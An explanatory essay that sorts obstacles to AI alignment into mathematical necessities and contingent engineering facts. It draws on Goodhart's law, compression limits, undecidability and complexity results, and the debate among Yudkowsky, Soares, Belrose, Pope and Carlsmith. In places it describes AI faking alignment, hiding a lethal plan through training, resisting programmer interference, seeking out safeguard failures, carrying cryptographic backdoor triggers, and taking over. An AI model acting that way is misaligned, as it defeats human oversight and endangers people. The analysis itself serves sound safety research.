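# Which obstacles to AI alignment are mathematical necessities and which are contingent engineering facts

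## What it means for an obstacle to be necessary

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its builders intend or value. *Difficulty of AI alignment*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of the subject, defines it more broadly as creating AI systems "such that running them is a good idea". Some researchers who expect alignment to be hard cite theorems about any system that searches for high-scoring options. Others cite how people build AI now, including the training methods they use, the companies they work in and the speed at which those companies compete. The theorems will hold however AI is built, but current training methods may soon be obsolete. Anyone who wants to know how much of the difficulty would remain with better tools or more time has to separate these kinds of reasons first.

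Four claims recur in the debate. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Two claims about Goodhart's law concern what happens when a system optimizes a stand-in for the intended goal. The fourth is that people cannot fully specify what they want.

### Goals, proxies and optimizers

An optimizer is any process that searches among options for those that score high on some measure. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists the basic components: a space of options, a function that scores each option, and the choice of a high-scoring option. By this definition, chess programs and hiring committees are both optimizers.

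Suppose a scout must pick basketball players knowing only their height. Her true goal, G, is how well each candidate will play. She instead optimizes a proxy, M, which is a rating she assigns by height. If both run from 0 to 100, a very tall candidate might have a rating of 90 and an ability of 60. The gap of 30 is the discrepancy, ξ (the Greek letter xi), so M = G + ξ. A short candidate who plays better than his height suggests has a negative ξ. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses this notation. An AI developer who trains a system to earn high marks from human reviewers is in the same position as the scout. G is how good the work is, M is the mark, and ξ is how far reviewers mark the work above or below its worth.

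Demski and Garrabrant argue that people do not know exactly what they want, and that optimization amplifies small differences between what they ask for and what they want. A proxy that correlates closely with the goal in ordinary cases may still lead away from it when strongly optimized.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The amplifying effect is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone relies on them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the effect. Garrabrant illustrated all four with basketball in *New paper* (2018), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit.

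- Regressional Goodhart: selecting for a high M also selects for a high ξ, so the chosen options tend to fall short of their scores. A random seven-footer in his twenties would probably play worse than the best player of the day, who stood only 6 ft 3 in.
- Extremal Goodhart: extreme values of M occur in circumstances unlike those in which M tracked G. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 ft 11 in (2.72 m), owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.
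- Causal Goodhart: M and G go together, but raising one does not raise the other. Someone who wishes to be taller notices that tall people play well and takes up basketball.
- Adversarial Goodhart: another agent with a different goal learns which proxy is in use and arranges to score well on it. Aspiring professionals lie about their height.

Regressional and extremal Goodhart matter most for a question about necessity because they require the fewest conditions, which leaves a builder fewer ways to avoid them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, setting a threshold c and admitting every option with M ≥ c is enough for both. Causal Goodhart also requires someone to intervene in the system, and adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own aims.

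Manheim and Garrabrant write that regressional Goodhart "cannot be avoided". Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, likewise calls some forms of the problem unavoidable because of what metrics are. But even this claim assumes that the metric is inexact. Demski and Garrabrant point out that none of the four Goodhart failures would affect a system that optimized the true goal directly. Whether a builder can avoid optimizing an inexact proxy is a separate question, which depends on how well people can specify goals.

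### Theorems and their premises

An obstacle is conditionally necessary if a theorem shows that it follows from certain premises. The theorem applies to every builder who meets those premises, and only to them. An obstacle is contingent if different tools, institutions or timing would remove it.

The premises of an impossibility theorem are easy to overlook. In *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), Brcic and Yampolskiy collected more than forty results that bear on AI. They write that an impossibility theorem shows that a problem has no solution "as described in the claim". They found some of the theorems too specific to apply widely and others dependent on unstated assumptions. Their table of results lists whether each one has been proved, often with a qualification. For example, one result on the impossibility of controlling AI holds "under degenerate conditions", and another on the impossibility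 of unambiguous communication holds "under strict assumptions".

Goodhart's law began as a saying that didn't mention distributions, but later mathematical versions state the premises they depend on. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, the outcome depends on how often ξ, the discrepancy between the measure M and the true goal G, takes extreme values. If ξ follows a normal distribution, where extreme values are very rare, the law holds only in a very weak form. If ξ follows a power law, where extreme values are much more common, and its tail is thicker than that of G, then M and G correlate negatively among the top values of M. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a more general treatment that doesn't assume G and ξ are statistically independent. These results give builders specific conditions to check when they want to know whether the harmful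 form applies.

### A limit that every compressor meets

File compression shows that a limit can be absolute and still do little harm. A lossless compressor is meant to shorten files while letting a decompressor recover the originals exactly. No lossless compressor can shorten every file, and counting is enough to prove it. There are eight strings of three bits but only seven shorter strings: four of two bits, two of one bit, and the empty string. A compressor that shortened all eight would have to give two of them the same output, and the decompressor could not tell which to restore. *Data Compression Explained* (Mahoney, 2010) explains that the same argument works at any length, since there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones.

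The proof that no lossless compressor can shorten every file does not assume that the files are small, so excluding small files does not avoid it. According to *Impossibly good compression*, sellers who claim to have such a compressor commonly reply that it does not work on files below a certain size, often 1,024 bits. But there are 2¹⁰²⁵ files of 1,025 bits and only 2¹⁰²⁵ − 1 shorter strings, so shortening all of those files would still compress at least two of them to the same string.

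Counting also shows that most strings hardly compress at all. At most one in 256 can shrink by exactly one byte, and at most one in 2⁸⁰ by exactly ten. But Mahoney remarks that most of the strings people care about do compress, including English text, images, software, sensor readings and DNA. The hosts of the podcast CoRecursive mention a result of 110,793,128 bytes, about a ninth of the original size, in a prize competition for compressing a gigabyte of Wikipedia text without loss. Even a file of random bits needs to grow by only one bit, because a compressor can store it unchanged after a bit that marks it as uncompressed. The limit on compression is mathematically necessary, but its practical effect depends on which files occur.

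Machine learning has limits with the same structure. One of the no-free-lunch theorems states that all learning algorithms perform equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) notes that almost no data drawn from such a uniform distribution would compress much, whereas real datasets compress very well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021) that the theorems also assume a learning algorithm is purely data-driven, which leaves no place for a model supplied by the user.

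Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* argues that such theorems often have no practical force because the real universe is a special case. It also gives a counterexample, the second law of thermodynamics, which can be read as a no-free-lunch theorem and does rule out perpetual motion machines. Deciding whether a theorem applies therefore requires checking whether the world meets its particular premise, and pointing out that the world is orderly is not enough.

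### Grades of necessity

Premises differ in how easily a builder can avoid them. Four grades are enough for alignment, and compression has an example of each.

1. True of every optimizer by definition. The counting limit has this standing among lossless compressors, since a program that evaded it would not be a lossless compressor.
2. True given premises a builder can hardly avoid. No program can find the shortest description of every file. The theorem assumes that the compressor is a computer program, and nobody knows how to build a machine that computes what programs cannot.
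3. True given premises a builder chooses. If a compressor treats the digits of π as random, a million of them take about 415,241 bytes, and a theorem of Claude Shannon's forbids anything better on that model. But some programs that print π are as small as 52 bytes, so a compressor that recognizes the digits goes far below the floor. Losslessness is a choice too: someone who sends photographs can discard detail that the eye will miss.
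4. Dependent on tools, institutions or timing. Patents on a compression method called LZW led some programmers to avoid the GIF image format. The patents expired in 2003, and the obstacle went with them.

Whether a builder chooses a premise or can hardly avoid it is a matter of judgement and depends on circumstances. A builder with no rivals can optimize less hard and accept a weaker product, but one with rivals may feel unable to. Arbital's entry on the difficulty of alignment describes a comparable case in computer security, where developers can make an operating system more secure, but this adds well over 5% to development time, and a project that skips the work gets ahead. Developers can in principle choose to do the work, but competition, which is a contingent fact, puts them at a disadvantage if they do.

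These grades are separate from difficulty, which Arbital's own scale measures. That scale runs from easy problems that somebody must still solve to problems that should have a solution, though nobody yet knows how to find it. An obstacle can rank high on one scale and low on the other. The counting limit is true by definition and its effect can be as small as one bit, whereas a patent is entirely contingent but may stop a project.

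### Existence and frequency

An existence claim is that a bad case is possible, while a frequency claim is about how often it occurs under a given way of building AI. For example, the counting argument proves only that every lossless compressor has some file it cannot shrink. Learning how often that happens requires a survey of the files on people's disks.

For every compressor there is a file it cannot shorten, but it does not follow that there is one file that no compressor can shorten. For any file of two bits or more, a programmer can write a compressor that turns that file into the single bit 0 and puts a 1 in front of every other file. Similarly, a proof that every proxy fails somewhere would not settle whether there is a situation in which all proxies fail, or whether a builder could pick a proxy that fails only where it does no harm.

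A worst-case guarantee covers every case, including those an adversary would choose. Brcic and Yampolskiy hold safety to this standard, which researchers model as a game against an ideal adversary. Performing well in the cases that arise is a weaker property, but it is often enough. For example, no known method, roughly speaking, can efficiently find the lowest-energy fold of every protein, but Arbital's entry on no-free-lunch theorems explains that biology uses proteins that fold reliably. Likewise, no procedure can decide for every program whether it will halt, but programmers can limit themselves to programs that do. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that impossibility results of this logical kind rule out a 100% guarantee of security, but these results do not rule out a 99.9% guarantee.

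Whether 99.9% is enough depends on the number of cases and how much damage a failure does. A system with a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each decision has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in a million independent decisions. That may be acceptable if people can repair the damage. But even one failure is too many if it is "catastrophic", a word Brcic and Yampolskiy reserve for states from which no return is possible.

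Compression is a reassuring example partly because nobody is searching for incompressible files. An optimizer does search, and what it finds depends on its measure, M. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a large and rich enough space of options must contain some that amount to adversarial strategies. This existence claim doesn't specify how common those options are. They also observe that typical options avoid extremal Goodhart, while optimizing too hard leads out of the typical range, so a strong search can turn a rare case into a common outcome. They illustrate this with a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A person who picks at random will almost certainly get a good apple. An optimizer picks the apple with the highest M, and if rot happens to raise M, it picks the rotten one every time.

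## The view that no one can solve alignment

Some researchers hold that no one could ever solve alignment, however good their tools. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who surveyed impossibility results with Brcic, wrote in 2021 that nobody had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that people could control a general AI in principle. He added that computer scientists usually check whether a problem can be solved before they invest in solving it. Others who share his view compare safe general AI to the perpetual motion machine, which inventors tried to build for centuries before physicists could explain why none would work.

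Showing that alignment is impossible takes positive arguments, not just the lack of a proof that it is possible. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, gathers many such arguments. Großmann doubts that human values define one fixed target, and he expects that even aligned systems could do harm once they interact with each other and with institutions. When he claims that alignment is not solvable, he means more narrowly that, even with a precise target, nobody can guarantee that a complex AI system will meet it across open-ended use.

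### How a harm-checker would solve the halting problem

The best-known argument comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in 2021. They generously assume that programmers can code a perfectly reliable set of rules against harming humans. They then ask whether a program could inspect any AI system and decide whether running it would do harm.

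The argument about harm depends on the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. Running the program doesn't always settle the question, since a program that is still going after a year might stop the next day. Alan Turing proved that no program can answer correctly in every case. The argument builds on his result in four steps.

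1. Suppose that a perfect harm-checker exists. For any program and input, it always finishes and correctly answers whether running the program on that input harms humans.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Build a system called HaltHarm that runs T on I in isolation, where T can hurt nobody, and afterwards performs a harmful action.
3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful action only if T stops. It is therefore harmful if T halts on I, and harmless if T runs forever.
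4. Ask the harm-checker about HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether T halts on I. Since this works for every T and I, the checker solves the halting problem, which no program can do. So there is no perfect harm-checker.

For example, T could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. Mathematicians have wondered since the eighteenth century whether such a number exists. A perfect harm-checker would settle the question just by inspecting HaltHarm. Very small programs can also be hard to predict. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a Turing machine (an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape) with only five working states that runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops.

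*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same contradiction more directly, using an AI that contains a copy of the checker. The AI runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict, so the checker is wrong whether it outputs "aligned" or "misaligned". Both arguments are cases of Rice's theorem. If a property concerns what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program can decide for every program whether it has that property.

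### What the proof leaves open

The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but people can still be right about a particular program. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, gives the example of a sorting algorithm, which programmers trust because a proof covers every list it could receive. An AI builder could likewise develop a system together with a proof that it is safe. A checker would then only have to confirm each step of the proof, which is mechanical. If the builder could not find a proof for one design, as with HaltHarm and the sums of primes, they could choose another.

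A checker could also refuse to clear any system it is unsure about, which would block some harmless systems but let no harmful ones through. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this strategy by definition, because they call a system containable only if a control strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict harm and allows it otherwise.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the suggestion that builders should keep to a restricted class of programs. They reply that formal verification, which means mathematically proving that software behaves as specified, works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. A superintelligence would run on a Turing-complete language, which can express any computation, and would take the state of the world as its input. They think that a superintelligence without these features could not help with epidemics, poverty or climate change.

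But programmers also write sorting algorithms in Turing-complete languages, and can still prove them correct. The ability to run any program isn't enough to make harm undecidable either. The proof treats T as harmless because T runs in isolation, so a machine that only ran programs in isolation would be safe whatever it ran. To make harm undecidable, the proof must also assume that the system can take an action that harms humans, and that this action may depend on an arbitrary computation. A useful AI must affect the world, so its builders can hardly remove every dangerous action, but they have some choice over which computations can trigger one. Whether any class of systems is both capable enough to be useful and simple enough to verify remains an open engineering question.

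### Machines that always halt

Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems from a finite set of components that provably have the desired property, combined only by operations that preserve it, instead of trying to verify arbitrary systems. Every system built this way would also have the property. They further require that every AI reach a final state within a fixed number of steps. A later version of the paper, published in 2025, is titled *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of AI alignment* after this requirement.

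A language model usually halts because developers cap the length of its output. An agent that calls the model in a loop may not, so Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that stops the whole agent after a set number of steps. They claim that alignment is decidable for a system that is guaranteed to halt.

If a system always halts, someone can check whether it is safe on a single input by running it and judging the output, but no general method can decide whether such a system is safe on every input. Suppose a system receives a number n, runs program T for n steps and does harm if T has stopped by then. This system always halts, and it is safe for every n exactly when T never halts. A method that could decide whether any such system is safe would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

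Limiting the length of the input closes this gap. If every input has L bits, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and a checker can in principle try them all. But a text of just 34 characters, at eight bits each, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues suggest keeping the work to around 2⁸⁰ steps, which would cover inputs of ten characters by this method.

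They also describe a less demanding remedy that doesn't require verifying the model. A judge program checks each output, and the system substitutes an approved reply for any output the judge rejects. This works for any model that halts and for inputs of any length, but someone must first write a judge that can recognize an aligned output, which moves the difficulty to specifying the goal. They concede that decidability "is not a solution for the alignment problem".

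### The cost of checking finite systems

Real computers have finite memory, so the halting problem is decidable for them in principle. Agarwal accepts that the undecidability result does not strictly apply to deployed language models, which have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision. For these systems, the obstacle is the amount of computation a check requires.

Großmann collects several results on how much computation verification can take. Even simple properties of ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, are NP-complete to verify, so a fast method for verifying them would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Each ReLU unit outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged, so n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, and an exact method may have to work through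 a great many of them. The worst case is harder still for one idealized kind of transformer, the design behind current language models. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), another preprint, extends such limits to systems with bounded inputs, but notes that not every specification is intractable.

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, also an unreviewed preprint, proves that checking an AI system for perfect safety is coNP-complete, which makes it as hard as confirming that a logical formula is true whatever values its variables take. The proof turns any formula into an AI system that reads one bit as the value of each variable and behaves safely exactly when those values make the formula true. The system is safe on all inputs if and only if the formula is always true, so a fast safety check would also be a fast way to check formulas.

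Yao's abstract extends this result to "non-zero error tolerances", but the proof requires a tolerance smaller than 2⁻ᵐ. One bad input out of 2ᵐ already produces an error rate of 2⁻ᵐ, so the tolerance permits no bad inputs.

Yao argues that high-stakes uses will demand an error rate of at most one in a billion, and that this falls within the range where verification is intractable. But one in a billion is smaller than 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the number of input bits, only if m is below 30. A system that reads 29 bits has about 537 million possible inputs, and a computer can try every one. For larger systems, about three billion random tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion. The theorem doesn't rule out this approach, though it takes a lot of testing and supports a conclusion only about inputs like those tested.

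*The Alignment Trap* also claims that safe networks have measure zero among all possible networks, so training would almost never reach one. The proof finds a small change to a network that reduces its margin of safety, but a small enough change reduces the margin only slightly. A network with twice the required margin would therefore remain safe, as would all networks close enough to it. In Yao's own experiment, 0.372% of 50,000 simple policies drawn at random, or about 186, met the safety threshold, which suggests that safe systems are rare but findable. If safe policies had measure zero, the draw would almost certainly have produced none. Builders also don't pick systems at random, just as programmers routinely write working sorting programs even though hardly any random string of characters is one.

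### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal's preprint, also unreviewed, sets out three properties that a checker should have. It should be sound (it never certifies a misaligned system), complete (it never rejects an aligned one) and tractable (its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the system). Agarwal argues that no checker can have all three, but that existing methods achieve any two.

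- Exact solvers are sound and complete for simple specifications on bounded networks, but may take exponential time.
- Bound-propagation tools, which calculate limits on a network's output, are sound and fast, but they certify only a limited region of inputs.
- Scoring systems by a proxy, such as ratings from human reviewers, is fast and passes every system that meets the proxy. Some of those systems may be misaligned.

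Part of the argument rests on the NP-hardness of verifying networks. The rest, which concerns evidence, assumes that alignment covers so wide a range of inputs that, for any finite set of tests, an aligned system and a misaligned one could give identical answers.

Agarwal illustrates this with a system that receives a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 and another with θ = 0.06 differ only on numbers between 0.04 and 0.06, so tests outside that interval cannot distinguish them. Any n tests leave a gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide, and two systems with different thresholds inside that gap would give the same outputs on all n tests.

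The example also shows how to avoid the problem. Agarwal's definitions give the checker access to the system itself, which in this case is a single number, θ. A checker that reads θ can simply compare it with 0.05. One that can't read θ can still separate the two systems with a single test at x = 0.05. The general proof rules out such a test by placing the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems after the tests are fixed. The result therefore applies only to checkers that observe behaviour without knowing which inputs to test. Checkers that examine a network's parameters are exempt, though they still face the computational demands of verification.

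Agarwal also tested a bound-propagation tool on a network with 32 hidden units, trained to keep its output at 0.5 or more throughout a square of inputs. The tool certified regions covering up to 49% of the square but returned no verdict for regions covering 64% or more. This result is better evidence that one fast tool gives loose bounds than it is for the trilemma, which Agarwal says it confirms. A slower exact solver could probably settle the question for so small a network.

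These results all concern checking whether a system is aligned, and a system can be aligned without anyone being able to prove it. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, a conference paper, examines how much work it takes to reach alignment. It proves that when there are enough objectives to agree on, some of this work is unavoidable no matter how much computing power is available. But it also constructs algorithms that achieve alignment in its model, so the barrier it identifies does not make alignment impossible.

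### Safe universal approximators

In *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, a second unreviewed preprint, Yao (2025) makes the boldest claim, that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible. A universal approximator is a type of neural network that can come as close as desired to any continuous function, given enough units. Yao argues that almost all functions are dense with "catastrophes", that universal approximators must be able to reproduce these, and that every useful network will therefore fail catastrophically.

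"Catastrophe" here means a point where a small change in the input causes a large change in the output, which need not be harmful. A smoke alarm, for example, is designed to go abruptly from silence to noise at a certain density of smoke. Conversely, a network that gave everyone the same dangerous advice would have no catastrophes in this sense.

Another error in the argument is to infer what every network of a given type must do from what that type can do. According to one of its theorems, once a network exceeds a certain size, the share of inputs on which it is stable shrinks exponentially towards zero. A network whose final-layer weights are all zero is a counterexample at any size. Its output never changes, so it is stable on every input.

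Yao then calculates the maximum complexity of a safe network, measured in neurons or parameters. In the worked example, this is 0.000028, less than a single neuron. The formula behind this figure makes the unstable share of inputs grow as the disturbances get smaller. That share should shrink, because a network that withstands large disturbances also withstands small ones. Yao acknowledges that a random input is unlikely to trigger a catastrophe in practice, which is much less alarming than the paper's title.

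### Worst cases and rare failures

Großmann is more careful about what the theorems establish. He concedes that people can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. He also says the complexity results are worst-case results and do not imply that every restricted system or alignment property is hard to verify. He still considers worst-case analysis appropriate when the goal is a general guarantee.

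*The Alignment Trap* gives another reason to focus on worst cases, which is that a capable system with the wrong objective would seek out the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. This is a good reason to worry about the worst inputs, but the complexity theorems also assume the worst systems, such as networks that encode difficult logical formulas. Someone who wants to verify a network has no reason to build one like that.

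An adversary might build a system like the one Yao describes, whose harmful behaviour depends on a secret cryptographic key, so that finding the trigger would be as hard as breaking the cryptography. Großmann cites a 2026 paper by Ball and colleagues that constructs language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Both are claims that such systems can exist. How often ordinary training would produce them is an empirical question.

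Großmann's strongest point is that rare failures add up with use, which can be shown without a theorem. By Yao's calculation, an AI that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails once in a billion decisions would fail about every 11.6 days. Großmann adds that a system able to copy itself could spread a single fault widely, and that competition may favour systems that perform well at the expense of alignment.

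Another argument, which its proponents call substrate-needs convergence, concerns machinery that can maintain and reproduce itself without people. A controller would have to sense what the machinery is doing, predict the effects and correct any that endanger humans, but it could track only a small fraction of those effects. Meanwhile, components whose side effects helped them survive and multiply would become more common, as in natural selection. Over time, the argument goes, the machinery would change the planet to conditions that suit it and make the planet uninhabitable for humans, whose bodies tolerate a narrower range of temperatures and pressures than computer hardware does.

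Proponents of this argument ask only for a statistical limit on the risk of human extinction, and they deny that anyone could establish one, so pointing out that safety needn't be perfect does not answer them. But they have not yet shown that selection would outpace every attempt at correction. Selection needs variation, and machinery that copied its components exactly would produce very little. The argument also applies only to machinery that no longer depends on people, which builders could decide not to make.

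## Two views on which alignment can be solved

Many of the people most worried about AI think alignment is possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligent AI made with anything like current techniques would take over the world. They trace much of the danger to facts about minds and optimization that any builder would face, though they think a mature science could overcome the difficulties these create. Nora Belrose, Quintin Pope and Joe Carlsmith are more hopeful, to differing degrees. They think the danger depends more on which kinds of AI people build and how those AIs are trained.

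### A textbook from the future

Yudkowsky sets a low bar for success in the 2022 MIRI essay *AGI Ruin*. He would accept a powerful AI that carried out one huge engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He doesn't ask for a proof of safety or a perfect match with human values. The theorems about perfect checkers don't affect his argument, because he expects builders to fail to meet even this much lower standard.

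He also writes that none of his argument is about anything "being impossible in principle". He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that work in practice.

His example of such an idea is the ReLU. Training a neural network involves sending a correction backwards through its layers, and each layer multiplies the correction by the slope of the function its units apply. For decades most networks used sigmoids, which are S-shaped curves with a slope of at most 1/4. Ten layers of sigmoids can therefore shrink a correction a millionfold, unless large weights make up for it. A ReLU passes a positive input on unchanged, so its slope there is 1 and it doesn't shrink the correction. ReLUs are also simpler than sigmoids, and researchers could have used them earlier if they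 had known how well they worked.

Yudkowsky's textbook remark implies that alignment is solvable, and he says that human scientists could overcome every difficulty he lists if they had 100 years and unlimited retries. Lacking the textbook is a contingent obstacle because it is a matter of timing. Having to succeed at the first dangerous attempt is also contingent if more time or better tools would allow safe practice. But the difficulties themselves would remain even if builders had the textbook, and builders would need it to deal with them.

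MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications*, an earlier summary of the position, says that people can build a friendly AI, but that the "large bounded extra difficulty" of doing so will take a lot of work and cleverness. It bases the claim that they can on the orthogonality thesis, which people more often cite as a cause for alarm. If an intelligent system can have almost any goal, it can have a good one. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* treats the thesis as a premise for claiming both that people can build a nice AI and that they can fail when they try.

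### Difficulties for any builder

In a later edition of *AGI Ruin*, MIRI traces the danger to three sources. The first is orthogonality, which means that a capable AI won't automatically be nice. The second is instrumental convergence, which means that very different goals tend to require the same means. An AI that only wanted to make paperclips would still have reasons to gain resources, improve itself and keep its programmers from interfering. Neither claim is about neural networks or the companies that train them. The third source is the technical difficulty of aiming an AI at the right goal. This one is partly about the present, since the essay says people are not on track to solve it.

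Yudkowsky gives several reasons why aiming an AI is hard. One is that abilities extend beyond the tasks that builders want. For example, any method that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. An AI powerful enough to prevent all other dangerous AI projects will therefore also be able to do great harm, and its builders must rely on it not to.

Builders have to train an AI while it is harmless and hope that its good behaviour carries over to situations where it could do harm, because they can't let it kill people and correct it afterwards. Yudkowsky makes this point about standard machine learning, but he thinks some version of it would hold for other methods, because nobody would try to align a superintelligence while it was already running unaligned. The argument assumes that builders start with an unaligned system and correct what it does. Builders who understood every part of a system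 before switching it on would depend less on its good behaviour carrying over.

Yudkowsky expects many alignment problems to appear only at high levels of ability. For example, an AI has to be fairly capable before it can pretend to be aligned. He guesses that about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear after this kind of deception does. He gets this figure by assuming, for lack of better information, that deception appears about midway through the sequence of problems.

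*Complexity of value* gives a reason why good behaviour might carry over to new problems less well than competence. Forming accurate beliefs may require only a few general rules that also work for new subjects, such as preferring simple hypotheses and those that fit the evidence. Human values have many independent parts, so an AI that has learned to act well on problems A, B and C may act badly on a very different problem D. This would affect any builder whose values were as complicated as ours, but perhaps not one whose values had a simple core.

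### Arbital's levels of difficulty

Arbital likewise looks for the source of the difficulty in "basic propositions in computer science", and denies that difficult problems must be unsolvable. It distinguishes six levels:

1. The solution is straightforward, but somebody must still carry it out.
2. The solution is straightforward for people who foresee the problem. Those who don't may adopt an early fix that later stops working.
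3. Added effort would solve the problem, but it costs time or resources, which gives careless projects a head start.
4. A straightforward solution should exist, but even careful work leaves a worrying chance of a hidden mistake.
5. No realistic amount of effort would solve the problem, so builders must choose designs that avoid it.
6. The problem ought to be solvable, but nobody is sure how. It may take genius, or many years of research in which each step depends on the last.

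Only the fifth level covers unsolvable problems, and even those are unsolvable only with realistic effort, and builders can look for a way around them. The textbook from the future would turn problems at the sixth level, where nobody knows the answer, into problems at the first, where builders only have to apply a known answer.

The same technical difficulty can do more or less harm depending on who else is building AI. Arbital argues that if even careless projects were so expensive that only a few groups could compete, those groups could agree not to race. If dozens or hundreds of groups could afford a careless project, such an agreement would be hopeless, and Arbital concludes that safety-minded developers would have to keep their work secret.

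### Seeing and changing a network

Belrose and Pope are much more hopeful in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), where they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Byrnes quotes and disputes many of their arguments in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023).

Belrose and Pope compare training an AI with raising a child. Parents can't see or edit the connections in a child's brain, so they rely on role models, rewards and punishments. These tools are crude, and children sometimes do the opposite of what their parents ask, but most people still grow up reasonably sociable. AI developers, by contrast, can read every weight in a network and calculate which changes would produce the behaviour they want. They also control all of the network's input, and can reset its memory and repeat an experiment as often as they like.

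Belrose and Pope also argue that training would tend to remove a model's secret plan to kill people. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to reduce errors on the training examples. They expect it to repurpose the circuitry behind the plan for something that improves performance.

This depends on how the plan affects the network's outputs. If the circuitry makes no difference to any training output, small changes to it don't change the error, so gradient descent doesn't directly alter it to reduce the error. Training might still repurpose the idle circuitry, but a network with spare capacity would gain less from this.

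Access to the weights also makes it easier to raise a system's score on a proxy, but it does not give developers a better measure of the true goal. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* points out that reviewers may approve a clever system that they would not choose if they understood it.

In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Soares (2023) grants that having the weights is a reason for hope, but says there is a "huge gap" between having them and understanding what they do, and that research to close it is slow. He still thinks people can probably work out what happens inside AIs, and that this should eventually give them the understanding they need for alignment. As with the textbook, he accepts that a solution exists but doubts that people will find it in time.

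Byrnes illustrates the gap by comparing a language model with an airplane. Explaining in a satisfying way why a model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, and not "banana", might take decades of work, whereas an airplane's designers can probably find out fairly quickly why it tends to pitch left in thin air. He thinks everyone should be able to accept both this and the fact that developers can inspect and adjust every weight. Neither fact is enough to make someone an optimist or a pessimist.

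His main objection is that the essay applies only to AIs trained much like current language models. He expects the most powerful future systems to learn more as brains do, changing their own weights while they think. Even reading a newspaper after testing would mean that such a system was no longer quite the one the developer had tested. Controlling its inputs would also be less effective, since it could discover something important just by thinking, as a person can while lying in bed. And people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it, so even if training removes a secret plan from a language model, brain-like learning may not.

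Belrose says the argument applies to any AI that developers align by directly adjusting its weights, not just to language models, and that developers can include continual learning in their experiments. She adds that unstable learning would harm an AI's abilities as well as its alignment, so pessimists need to explain why alignment would suffer more. Her argument still relies on direct access to the weights, which developers would lack if they could only reward and punish an AI from outside.

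### Carlsmith on systems that follow instructions

The philosopher Carlsmith grants Yudkowsky and Soares much more than Belrose and Pope do. His *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), written shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic, examines the central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In his reconstruction, current training gives AIs a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn high scores. Such an AI would most want a world that people would find almost worthless. A superintelligent AI could take over and create that world, so it would.

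Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that optimizing slightly wrong long-term goals hard enough would ruin the world. He also accepts that current methods are unlikely to get those goals exactly right. It follows that developers can't use current methods to build what Yudkowsky calls a sovereign AI, one with values so good that people could safely let it run the future without correction. Carlsmith answers that nobody needs to build one. He thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions and don't resist being shut down or try to seize power. Yudkowsky uses the word "corrigible" for an AI that is safe even though its values aren't exactly right.

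According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and Soares also consider corrigible AI the better aim for now. They part ways over whether anyone can build it.

Carlsmith's argument for this relies on a distinction between caring about actions and caring about outcomes. Suppose that telling one lie today would save an AI from telling five lies next week. An AI that wanted to minimize its lies would tell the one, but an AI that refused to lie would not, even though it could foresee the other five. Carlsmith wants AIs to treat following instructions as the second AI treats not lying. Such an AI would obey an order to shut down, even though it could follow no more instructions afterwards.

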